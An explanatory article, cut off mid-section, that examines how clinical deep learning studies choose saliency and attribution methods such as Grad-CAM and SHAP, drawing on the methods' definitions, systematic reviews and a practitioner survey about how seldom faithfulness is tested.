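# Why clinical deep learning researchers choose explanation methods by popularity rather than measured faithfulness

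## Explanation methods and what it means for one to be faithful

An explanation method produces an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. Clinical deep learning researchers often add one because a deep neural network computes a diagnosis from a scan or patient record using millions of learned numbers, without giving reasons a doctor could check. Most methods give each pixel, image region or measurement a score, called an attribution, that represents its influence on the output. Scores drawn as colours over an image form a heatmap, or saliency map. Dozens of methods exist, but clinical researchers mostly use a few, chiefly Grad-CAM and SHAP, and seldom test whether the explanation matches what the model computed.

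*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) gives a typical example. The team trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network (one that passes an image through many layers of small pattern detectors), on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health. On one test radiograph, the network correctly flagged a lesion (a mass or nodule) that a radiologist had marked with a box. The team then made heatmaps of that prediction with different methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME. Grad-CAM stretches a 10 × 10 grid over the whole picture, which produces soft blobs, while LIME scores irregular patches of similar pixels, which produces a mosaic. The team also measured how strongly each method concentrated its scores on the chest, using several hundred radiographs per hospital. LIME's results correlated only weakly with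 those of Grad-CAM and SHAP, with rank correlations between 0.06 and 0.45.

A researcher with room for one figure would be wrong to choose an explanation map because it highlights the nodule, according to Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists. They argue that this turns an auditing tool into a source of confirmation bias. Agreement between maps is not enough to justify a choice either. In a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), most methods marked the lesion in a malignant scan, but their maps varied much more for a scan without a lesion. Some of the agreement may simply reflect the presence of one obvious feature in the image. To choose on better grounds, a researcher has to know what each method calculates.

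### What the methods calculate

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), who introduced *Grad-CAM*, begin at the last convolutional layer of a network. That layer holds a stack of small grids, or channels, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$, and let $y^c$ be the network's raw score for class $c$, here "lesion". The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score rises as that one value rises. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions to get a single weight per channel:

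$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels according to their weights and sets negative values to zero, an operation with the name ReLU:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

The X-ray network has 1,024 channels on a 10 × 10 grid, so each heatmap cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The final step of a DenseNet averages each channel and takes a weighted sum. As Chapagai and colleagues point out, this means that the heatmap's values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The heatmap therefore accurately shows how much each cell contributes to the score at the last layer. But each cell's value comes from more than a hundred earlier layers that mix information from a wide area, so a high value does not prove that the evidence lies in the pixels beneath that cell.

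Selvaraju and colleagues also presented Grad-CAM as class-discriminative, meaning that it marks the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for the label "dog". But *CASE* (2025) found that for some natural photographs, Grad-CAM drew nearly the same map for a network's first and second choice of label. If that happened on a chest X-ray, the map for "lesion" could look almost identical to the map for "pneumonia".

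LIME ignores the network's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the network's score for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model $g$ to those scores:

$$\arg\min_g\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's score for the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the altered copy differs more from the original, and $\Omega$ keeps the number of superpixels in the explanation small. The coefficients of $g$ become the heatmap. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies per explanation.

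LIME's inventors conceded that it cannot capture everything. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no superpixel is responsible, and the same problem would arise with a network that responded to the overall exposure of a radiograph. A linear fit may also be poor when the network behaves non-linearly even close to the image being explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the randomness of the copies makes the fit uncertain.

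SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat features as the players and the prediction as the payout. Suppose the features become known one at a time, in every possible order. The score of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ becomes known:

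$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the full set of features, and $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores plus a base value sum to the model's output (local accuracy), absent features get zero (missingness), and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more (consistency).

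The theorem is sound, but it takes the meaning of "absent" as given, and most of the practical difficulty is in defining it. A network cannot run on half an image, so the missing values have to be filled in. The usual approximation takes them from other cases as if features were independent, which can combine one patient's kidney function with another's potassium level in a way that no real patient could have. The number of subsets also doubles with every added feature, so nearly all SHAP values for deep networks are estimates. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is in effect LIME's regression with a different weighting of the samples. The X-ray team used a different estimator, expected gradients, with 50 background radiographs. The "SHAP" results in two papers may therefore come from quite different calculations.

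Expected gradients is a relative of integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A plain gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters, because a network that is already certain barely reacts to a small change. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline image $x'$, often all black, fading in the real image $x$, and adding up the gradients on the way:

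$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, and 20 to 300 runs of the network are enough to compute them. Because of the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of zero regardless of how the network uses it. Air looks dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline pushes the scores toward zero in the region that shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall.

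Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example in which their method, integrated gradients, and the Shapley value assign credit differently. The function is $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole rise because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the straight path from baseline to input. In the Shapley calculation, changing either variable alone leaves the output at 0, so whichever changes second gets the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each variable ½. Neither answer is mistaken, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". They argued that integrated gradients is the natural choice within its class, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that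 later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they repair the result with different sets of axioms. Axioms therefore narrow the choice of methods but don't determine which notion of credit suits a radiograph.

Attention maps come from transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and repeatedly update an internal description of each patch using the descriptions of the others. In its simplest form, an attention layer outputs $\sum_j\alpha_j\bar{x}_j$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the description of patch $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its attention weight. One kind of map shows the last layer's weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to trace them back to the input. Gradient-weighted versions add information about a chosen class, which raw attention lacks.

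Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, distinguish attention weights, which are evidence, from the claim that a large weight marks an important patch, which is an interpretation. They hold that earlier experiments disproved this interpretation. It is still easy to take the weights for the model's reasons, because they are read directly from the model rather than estimated. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, compared attention maps with other common explanation methods on four medical datasets and found that the maps' usefulness depended on the context.

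Grad-CAM also runs on transformers, with mixed results. It gave more precise maps than gradient attention rollout on blood-cell and breast-ultrasound images in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025). But it spread its scores almost evenly over the image when applied to Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray transformer.

### Faithful, plausible, well placed, stable

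People judge these maps by four properties. The standard definitions of the main two come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define **faithfulness** as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and **plausibility** as how convincing it is to people. In medicine, plausibility mostly means agreement with what an expert expects to see. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Their reason is that any explanation simpler than the whole model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input where it fails. The useful test is therefore whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of case.

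**Localisation** is how well a heatmap overlaps the region that experts marked as diseased. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures of it. The hit rate is the share of cases where the highest-scored pixel falls inside the radiologist's outline. Mean intersection over union divides the area shared by the heatmap and the outline by the total area they cover, so it penalises heatmaps that are too large or diffuse. Both measures compare the heatmap with a radiologist's outline rather than with the model's computation. These can differ. For example, a radiologist outlines the whole of an enlarged heart, but the network may need only its edges.

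**Robustness** is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Jacovi and Goldberg link it to faithfulness through the assumption that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. If so, an explanation that changes a lot between such inputs is suspect. But robustness is weak evidence of faithfulness. A procedure that coloured in the lungs on every radiograph would be very robust and fairly plausible, but it would not explain how the network made its predictions.

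Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate these properties. Radiographers place a small metal "L" or "R" on the film to show the patient's left or right. In the hypothetical dataset, every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" and every X-ray without one has an "L", and a network learns to read only the letter. Method A highlights the letter, so it is perfectly faithful, but any radiologist would reject its maps as absurd. Method B colours random stretches of bone. Its maps have nothing to do with the network, but they look sensible and sometimes land on a fracture, so it scores higher on localisation.

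Plausibility and faithfulness could also differ for the nodule on the NIH radiograph. A Grad-CAM map centred on the nodule is plausible, but its faithfulness depends on whether the lesion score would drop if the nodule were gone, which the map cannot show. If the score stayed high because the network was relying on the type of scanner, for example, the map would be plausible but unfaithful. Wienholt and colleagues found the opposite case when they examined a wrong diagnosis of pneumothorax. All four of their explanation methods pointed to a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. The maps were implausible because a tube is not a sign of trapped air, but they revealed the shortcut that the model had taken.

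People also confuse whether an explanation is faithful with whether the prediction is correct. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for the DenseNet's false positives were about as concentrated on the chest as those for its true positives. This result is compatible with Grad-CAM being faithful, because a confident false positive is based on something in the chest that resembles disease, and a faithful map would highlight it.

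### Post-hoc methods and models that are interpretable by design

All the methods above are post-hoc: researchers apply them to a finished model and leave the model as it is. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, contrast them with models that explain their decisions through their own structure. MedicalPatchNet is one of these. It cuts a 512 × 512 chest X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately with the same network, and averages the scores $z_i$ to reach the result:

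$$Z=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i$$

The heatmap shows the $z_i$ themselves, the patch scores from which MedicalPatchNet calculates its class score. The DenseNet's Grad-CAM map also adds up to the class score, but a patch score in MedicalPatchNet cannot depend on anything outside its patch. Across ten findings, the model nearly matched an ordinary network with the same core, scoring 0.907 against 0.908 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking of sick above healthy and 0.5 is chance.

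This design cannot combine signs from distant parts of the chest, and how it processes each patch remains opaque. Jacovi and Goldberg would still test such models, because they treat "inherently interpretable", a label once given to attention too, as a claim that needs checking like any other.

### What "popular" can mean

The claim that researchers choose an explanation method for its popularity is about their motives, which the usual figures don't measure. One figure is the share of published studies that use the method, which depends heavily on whether the count covers all clinical deep-learning papers or only those that include an explanation. Another is the number of citations, but the Grad-CAM paper is cited in every field that works with images, and by its critics. The most direct evidence is the reason researchers give, in a paper or when asked, although they may leave it out or come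 up with it after choosing the method.

In *Is Grad-CAM Explainable in Medical Images?*, Suara, Jha and colleagues (2023) used a popular explanation method without measuring its faithfulness. They trained a network to find metastases in images of lymph-node tissue and printed Grad-CAM heatmaps for a selection of images. They described Grad-CAM as "popular" and listed its earlier uses on lung, breast and brain tumours. The paper does not establish that popularity decided the choice, because they also said that the method lets clinicians see which regions contributed most to the model's decision. They measured the accuracy of the classifier but left the accuracy of the heatmaps to future research, so it is unknown whether the heatmaps are faithful.

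## Which methods clinical studies use and how often they test them

The lymph-node study by Suara and colleagues, which printed Grad-CAM heatmaps and left their accuracy to future work, is a single case. Finding out how typical it is requires reading a few hundred papers and recording which explanation method the researchers used and how, if at all, they checked it. Several teams have done this for particular areas of medicine, most of them in 2026. Their counts agree fairly well on which methods are common but are less informative about testing, because most of the teams did not separate tests of faithfulness from other checks, and some did not count tests at all.

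### Cancer imaging

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) provides the largest count. It is a scoping review, which maps what a field has done without pooling the results. The review searched PubMed and Scopus for papers published from 2017 through 2024 and found 2,715 records. Removing duplicates and reviews left 2,324, reading titles and abstracts left 581, and reading the full texts left 371 studies, 200 of them from 2024. All of them used radiological images such as CT, MRI, ultrasound or mammograms. The review excluded microscope slides and skin photographs, so Suara and colleagues' paper would not have qualified.

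A study also had to focus on explainability, interpretability or trustworthiness, and the team excluded papers that mentioned these only in passing. The 371 studies are therefore the ones in cancer-imaging AI most focused on explanations, and if anything one would expect them to test explanations more than other studies do. Deep learning was the main approach in 260 of them, while 67 used older machine-learning methods and 37 mixed the two. Many of the older methods use radiomics, numerical measurements of a tumour's shape and texture computed from the scan.

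Most studies (305, or 82.2%) used only post-hoc explanation methods. Another 45 combined them with a model that is interpretable by design, and 21 used an interpretable model alone. Among the 305 post-hoc studies, 163 used visual maps and 111 scored the relevance of features, mostly with SHAP. The other 31 used text, similar cases, simplified copies of the model, or a combination of types. Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM (class activation mapping) account for 73 of the 163 visual studies (44.8%), which is less than the majority Fotopoulos claims.

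The balance between the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and SHAP, depends on the type of scan. In mammography, 19 of 46 studies used Grad-CAM and 3 used SHAP. In MRI, 30 of 104 used Grad-CAM and 22 used SHAP. SHAP was more common in CT, where 50 of 139 studies used it and 29 used Grad-CAM. Across all 289 studies, 78 used Grad-CAM and 75 used SHAP, or roughly a quarter each. Both methods are far more common than most of their rivals, but at least 136 studies, nearly half, used neither.

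The reversal in CT may reflect the type of data more than researchers' preferences. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so it cannot explain a model that takes a table of radiomic measurements, but SHAP can. Fotopoulos does not give separate shares for deep-learning studies, so it is unclear how much of SHAP's popularity comes from models that use tables.

On testing, the headline figure is that 178 studies (48%) reported no validation of the explanation. The other 193 divide as follows:

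| Kind of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Opinion of experts or users | 104 |
| Mixed methods | 74 |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 |
| Agreement with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 |

Among the studies that validated their explanations, the largest group (104) typically had doctors judge whether an explanation looked reasonable, which checks plausibility. Another 178 studies did no validation, so about three quarters of all the studies had no check on the explanation beyond human opinion.

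The number of studies that tested faithfulness could be anywhere from close to zero to 84, or 23% of the total. Ten studies used quantitative metrics, and another 74 used mixed validation, usually expert feedback paired with one of the other kinds, so some of those used metrics too. But the most common metrics were measures such as the area under the curve (AUC), which scores how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A network's AUC stays the same whichever heatmap researchers draw over the scan, or if they draw none. Fotopoulos concedes that most of these metrics assess the prediction rather than the explanation, and writes that few studies used metrics designed for explanations, which suggests the number is closer to zero.

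The count of 193 is generous because the team counted evaluations of an explanation's usability and reasoning as validation even when the researchers had not called them that. About three quarters of mammography and ultrasound studies reported some validation, compared with fewer than half of CT and MRI studies. Experts assessed SHAP in fewer than a third of the studies that used it.

Some of the review's counts are inconsistent. Those for the four kinds of validation sum to 196, not 193. Fotopoulos attributes the difference to overlap, although a study that used two kinds should have been counted as "mixed". The review also counts 78 Grad-CAM studies across three types of scan but only 73 studies in the whole visual group, perhaps because a few of the Grad-CAM studies were counted in the combined or hybrid groups.

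Some of the review's percentages by scan type don't match its study counts. It puts validation in mammography at 76.9%, but 76.9% of 46 studies is 35.4 studies. The mammography percentages for Grad-CAM use, validation and expert validation would all fit a group of 26, which suggests that they come from a smaller subset, so the shares by scan type are best treated as approximate. The main totals are not affected, since the post-hoc, hybrid and interpretable groups sum to 371, as do the studies with and without validation. The data for most papers also come from a single reader, with a colleague checking ten papers from each batch.

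### Dentistry, oral cancer, brain tumours and bone disease

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) looked specifically for faithfulness tests. They searched six databases in April and May 2026 and included 61 studies. Only studies that contained an explanation were eligible. Some used several methods, so the review counted 76 uses in total, including 36 of Grad-CAM, 9 of attention maps and 6 of SHAP. No study used Grad-CAM twice, so it made up 47% of uses and appeared in 59% of studies. Seven more studies used close variants, such as Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM.

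None of the 61 studies tested faithfulness. In 56 of them, someone checked whether the heatmap highlighted an anatomically sensible area, though usually by eye. Only six measured localisation formally. Clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 studies, and one study measured clinicians' trust.

The count of zero depends partly on what qualifies as formal faithfulness testing. Two studies evaluated their explanations by ablation, which generally means removing a component and recording what changes, and eight more made quantitative assessments, for example of how saliency was distributed. Al-Hammad and colleagues decided that the quantitative assessments were not formal faithfulness tests, and they did not count the ablations either. A more lenient reader might count one or two studies, but testing seems uncommon among the 61 under any definition.

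Only 10 of the 61 dental studies in Al-Hammad and colleagues' table used more than one explanation method, so few could compare methods. Of the 36 that used Grad-CAM, 28 used no other method, and 16 of those 28 evaluated it only qualitatively. Al-Hammad and colleagues found no planned comparison of methods on faithfulness, and they add that repeated use of a method does not establish that it suits dental images.

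Explanation methods appear less common in reviews that also include studies without them. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) covered 127 studies that classified photographs of the mouth. Only 47 of them (37%) included an explanation, although 119 discussed clinical deployment. Grad-CAM appeared in 31 studies, which is two thirds of those with an explanation but only a quarter of the total. Attention maps appeared in five studies, SHAP and plain saliency maps in three each, and LIME in one. The review did not count tests of the explanations. One reviewer did all the screening, and no second person verified it.

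*A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations were rarer still. Of 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026, 40 (18.8%) used any explanation method, 130 explicitly used none, and 43 did not address the matter. Part of the reason may be that more than a third of the studies did segmentation alone, in which the network outlines the tumour, and the outline already shows where the network located it. Only 6 of the 61 studies that reported the Dice coefficient, the standard score for such outlines, used an explanation method, compared with 22% of the other 152 studies.

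Brak and colleagues name Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME as the most common methods, but they report too little data to rank them. They list 15 of the 40 studies individually and mark the method as "unspecified" for eight. In the remaining seven, SHAP appears four times and Grad-CAM and LIME three times each. They describe extracting data on whether a study had an explanation and whether it assessed physicians' trust, but they don't mention any test of the explanation itself.

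Osteoporosis studies show the same pattern as the dental studies. Raja and Reddy (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis*, reviewed 58 studies, 10 of which had explanation as their main theme. They report that no study measured the faithfulness or robustness of its explanations, and that none compared methods on the same data. The method used depended on the type of data, with SHAP applied to tables and Grad-CAM or attention maps to images.

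These negative findings deserve some caution. Raja and Reddy had not completed a formal appraisal of the studies' quality, and their table of explanation methods contains at least one error, listing HealthiVert-GAN, which generates images of vertebrae, as an example of SHAP in a risk calculator. Despite this error, they could easily be right that nobody ran a test, and the dental team independently reached the same result.

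*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of clinical work but far fewer studies, with 10 on imaging, 16 on diagnosis and 10 on rehabilitation. SHAP was the most common method, used in 21 of the 36 studies, followed by Grad-CAM in about 12 and LIME in about 11. It is unclear why the last two counts are approximate. SHAP probably leads because most of the diagnosis and rehabilitation studies used clinical scores, laboratory values or sensor readings, whereas Grad-CAM was the most common method in the imaging studies. Aravindkumar and colleagues say that many of the imaging studies reported explanations only qualitatively and that relatively few studies measured faithfulness or stability, but they give no number.

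The table compares the six reviews. "Required" means that a review included only studies with an explanation or a model interpretable by design.

| Review | Field | Studies | With an explanation | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Tested faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fotopoulos | Cancer scans | 371 | Required | 78 of 289 | 75 of 289 | No separate count |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | Dental images | 61 | Required | 36 | 6 | 0 |
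| Goodmaker and colleagues | Mouth photographs | 127 | 47 | 31 | 3 | No count |
| Brak and colleagues | Brain tumour MRI | 213 | 40 | No full count | No full count | No count |
| Raja and Reddy | Bone disease | 58 | No full count | No full count | No full count | 0 |
| Aravindkumar and colleagues | Mixed healthcare | 36 | Required | About 12 | 21 | No count |

The rows should not be added together. The reviews overlap in time and partly in subject, so a brain tumour study could appear in both the first and the fourth, and the teams defined "explanation" and "test" differently.

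*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reports that 22 of the 78 studies it reviewed measured faithfulness. That is 28% of all the studies and 35% of the 63 that had an explanation, far higher than in any of the other fields. These figures would change the last column if the review were reliable.

However, the paper does not list the 78 studies. Its bibliography has only 75 entries, most of which are guidelines, regulations, general machine-learning papers and the like. About ten describe models for fetal ultrasound. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp refer readers to an online archive for their screening data, but the paper itself does not identify the 22 studies that ran a test. They also define faithfulness measures loosely, including the pointing game, which measures localisation by hit rate.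 The figure of 22 is not strong enough to set against the zeros from dentistry and bone disease.

### Borrowed methods and new ones

Earlier evidence from beyond medicine suggests that researchers test explanation methods least often when they take them ready-made. In *What's meant by explainable model*, Mainali and Weber (2023) searched Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2022, in any field, that applied a model to a practical problem, used a post-hoc method and described the model as explainable or interpretable. They kept 187 papers, all free to read, and 152 of these (81%) did not evaluate the explanation in any way.

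They applied a lenient standard, accepting any qualitative or quantitative experiment that assessed the explanation's quality, including a case study. Of the 35 papers that met this standard, they describe 16 in detail. Five of those 16 used some measure of stability or faithfulness, and four measured fidelity, which is how closely a simplified explanation reproduces the model's outputs. The others included studies of counterfactual methods, which show how an input would have to change to alter the prediction. Researchers judged these methods by criteria such as how few features had to change.

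Mainali and Weber also sort the papers by where the method came from. The percentages in the last column follow from their counts.

| Source of the explanation | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Share not evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | 10 | 92 | 90% |
| LIME library | 3 | 14 | 82% |
| Several methods combined | 6 | 13 | 68% |
| New method | 16 | 33 | 67% |

Researchers who proposed their own explanation method evaluated it about a third of the time, while those who used the SHAP library did so about a tenth of the time. A likely reason is that researchers have to justify including a new method in a paper, whereas a well-known one is already accepted. The difference could also come from the kinds of paper involved, since a paper that proposes a method is about explanation, while one that applies SHAP to a disease model may be about the disease.

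Although 102 of the 187 papers in this review used the SHAP library, that is not evidence that SHAP is popular, because Mainali and Weber included only papers that cited SHAP or LIME. The same rule excluded most papers that used Grad-CAM alone. One author read all the full texts, and the sample ends in 2022, before most of the clinical studies in the 2026 reviews. The 81% therefore should not be read as an estimate for clinical deep learning today. It is higher than the 48% in cancer imaging, perhaps partly because Fotopoulos counted a clinician's opinion as validation even where the researchers had not presented it that way.

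### What the counts leave open

These figures don't show that the untested explanations were unfaithful. Some of the Grad-CAM maps in these reviews may be quite accurate, but without a test, readers can't tell from the paper whether a map is faithful or misleading.

The reviewers could also count only what researchers reported. A team might run a deletion test, which removes the highest-scored pixels first to see how fast the prediction falls, and leave it out of the paper for lack of space. It might also drop its heatmaps from the paper because they failed the test. A review that requires an explanation, like the dental one, would then leave out that study. This may happen often, though nothing in the reviews suggests it.

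Later researchers could run the missing tests on published models, but they would need access to the models. In cancer imaging, 65 of the 371 studies (17.5%) shared some or all of their code, counting those that offered it only on request.

The counts are least informative about why researchers chose a method. If every team in the dental review had concluded from a careful reading of the technical literature that Grad-CAM was the most faithful method for its network, the review would still show 36 studies with Grad-CAM and no faithfulness tests, because a team can rely on someone else's benchmark without running its own. The dental and bone reviews do rule out, if they are accurate, that researchers measured the faithfulness of several methods on their own model, reported the results and chose the most faithful one.

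A review could better show why researchers choose a method by recording the reason each paper gives. None of the eight teams describes doing this. Fotopoulos comes closest, recording the purpose of the explanation. Early studies tended to give broad aims, such as improving interpretability, and later ones more specific aims, such as letting a radiologist confirm the position of a lesion. But these are reasons for having an explanation, and most would apply equally to Grad-CAM, LIME or integrated gradients.

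Fotopoulos attributes the dominance of post-hoc methods largely to how easy they are to implement and how many kinds of model they fit. Raja and Reddy write that bone researchers have no evidence for preferring one method to another "beyond convenience and data type". Both views are plausible, and several of the reviews support the point about data type, since they find different methods used for tables and images. The point about convenience is the reviewers' own interpretation, since neither team reports collecting the researchers' reasons.

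## The reasons researchers give for their choice

None of the eight review teams recorded why researchers chose one explanation method over another, so the best available evidence comes from asking people who use these methods. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved an explanation. Their paper, *Position*, argues that the field needs clearer definitions and tests more than new methods. Nine respondents had used only models that are interpretable by design. The main results cover the other 34, who had all used post-hoc methods and of whom 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

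### Ease, popularity and rigour

Respondents had to say why they had chosen a specific method over others in its class, such as SHAP over integrated gradients, which both produce attributions. They could give several answers. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Reason for the choice | Post-hoc users (34) | Interpretable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 (52.9%) | 5 (55.6%) |
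| Popular | 16 (47.1%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Rigorous research and testing behind it | 10 (29.4%) | 6 (66.7%) |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 8 (23.5%) | 3 (33.3%) |

Nearly half of the 34 post-hoc users said they chose a method partly because it was popular, which is the most direct evidence that popularity affects the choice. Popularity was not clearly the main reason, though. Two more people cited ease, but that difference means little in a group this small. Sampling error alone could put the true share citing popularity anywhere from about 31% to 63%.

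The 34 respondents gave 52 answers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report which answers came from the same respondent. As many as 10 of the 16 who cited popularity may also have cited rigorous research. Ease and popularity are also hard to separate, because a widely used method tends to attract tutorials and well-maintained code.

The ten people who cited rigorous research may not all have looked at measurements of faithfulness. Someone who picked SHAP because of Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem could have given this answer, but the theorem doesn't establish how well estimated SHAP values reflect a particular network. The number who relied on measured faithfulness is therefore probably below ten. None of the four published answers covers technical fit, so a respondent who used Grad-CAM because it suits convolutional networks might have chosen "easy to implement" instead.

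Popularity can be a reasonable basis for choosing an explanation method. Thousands of users have probably found most of the bugs in a popular piece of software, and readers will know how to interpret its output, though neither of these makes the explanation faithful.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by "popular". The 24 who used attribution methods named 16 different techniques, a surprisingly wide spread if many of them chose by popularity. Perhaps each meant popular within their own specialty. Eight of the 34 (23.5%) said they had not known which method to choose, and someone in that position could easily copy their colleagues.

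### How they checked the explanations

Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked how respondents had evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to their subject, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Another five did no evaluation but expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what they had anticipated. Three did no evaluation and were unsure whether the explanations were correct.

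Researchers who compare an explanation with expert knowledge, or accept it because it looks right, are judging its plausibility. The 12 who used a metric are the most likely to have measured faithfulness, but the published results don't show what their metrics measured. Still, 12 of 34 is a higher rate of quantitative testing than the clinical reviews found, perhaps because about two thirds of the respondents who gave a research area were computer scientists.

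Fifteen respondents (44.1%) said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. This may help to explain the reasons in the table, since people can't choose the most faithful method if they don't know how to measure faithfulness. Still, 26 of the 34 respondents said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

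The nine people who used only interpretable models were more likely than the others to cite rigorous research, but with groups this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. They cited popularity about as often as the others, so choosing by popularity doesn't seem peculiar to post-hoc methods. None of the nine used a quantitative metric. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this reasonable because they hold that interpretable models are faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test.

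### Faithfulness tests at machine-learning conferences

Researchers who develop explanation methods test faithfulness much more often. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers. The papers came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences, between 2023 and 2025. In 56% of them, the researchers claimed to have run experiments to validate explanation faithfulness. The share ranged from 49% to 63% across the six conference editions.

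The figure is approximate, since Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They used the model only to record what researchers claimed, so some of the experiments may have been poor tests of faithfulness. Only about 18% of the papers were mainly about attributions or heatmaps. Many of the rest studied networks in other ways, such as looking for human-understandable concepts inside them.

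Even so, the contrast with clinical studies is large, since the dental and bone-disease reviews found no faithfulness tests. Stricter counting explains only part of the gap, because a lenient count would raise the dental figure only to 16%.

More likely, most of the gap exists because the two groups write different kinds of paper. About 77% of the conference papers proposed a new explanation method, and researchers who propose a method have to persuade reviewers that it works. A dentist who adds Grad-CAM to a cavity-detection model instead has to show them that the model detects cavities. Mainali and Weber's figures for new and borrowed methods also support this explanation.

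In about three quarters of the conference papers, specialists compared their work with existing methods, so older methods do get tested. Clinical researchers could argue that they don't need to repeat these tests. But a method that is faithful for one network may be less faithful for another. For example, a good result on photographs of animals may not hold for dental X-rays.

### Choosing between explanations that conflict

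People may misremember why they chose a method, or give the reason that sounds most respectable. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) got closer to the moment of choice by showing people pairs of conflicting explanations and asking which one they would rely on (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024).

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. All used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Clinical researchers may rarely notice such conflicts if, like most of the dental researchers, they run only one method.

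The interviewees did not mind if two methods gave different numbers. All but one said that the numbers weren't comparable across methods. They cared about whether the methods picked out the same top features, in the same order, and whether each feature pushed the prediction in the same direction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, the simplest of which is feature agreement:

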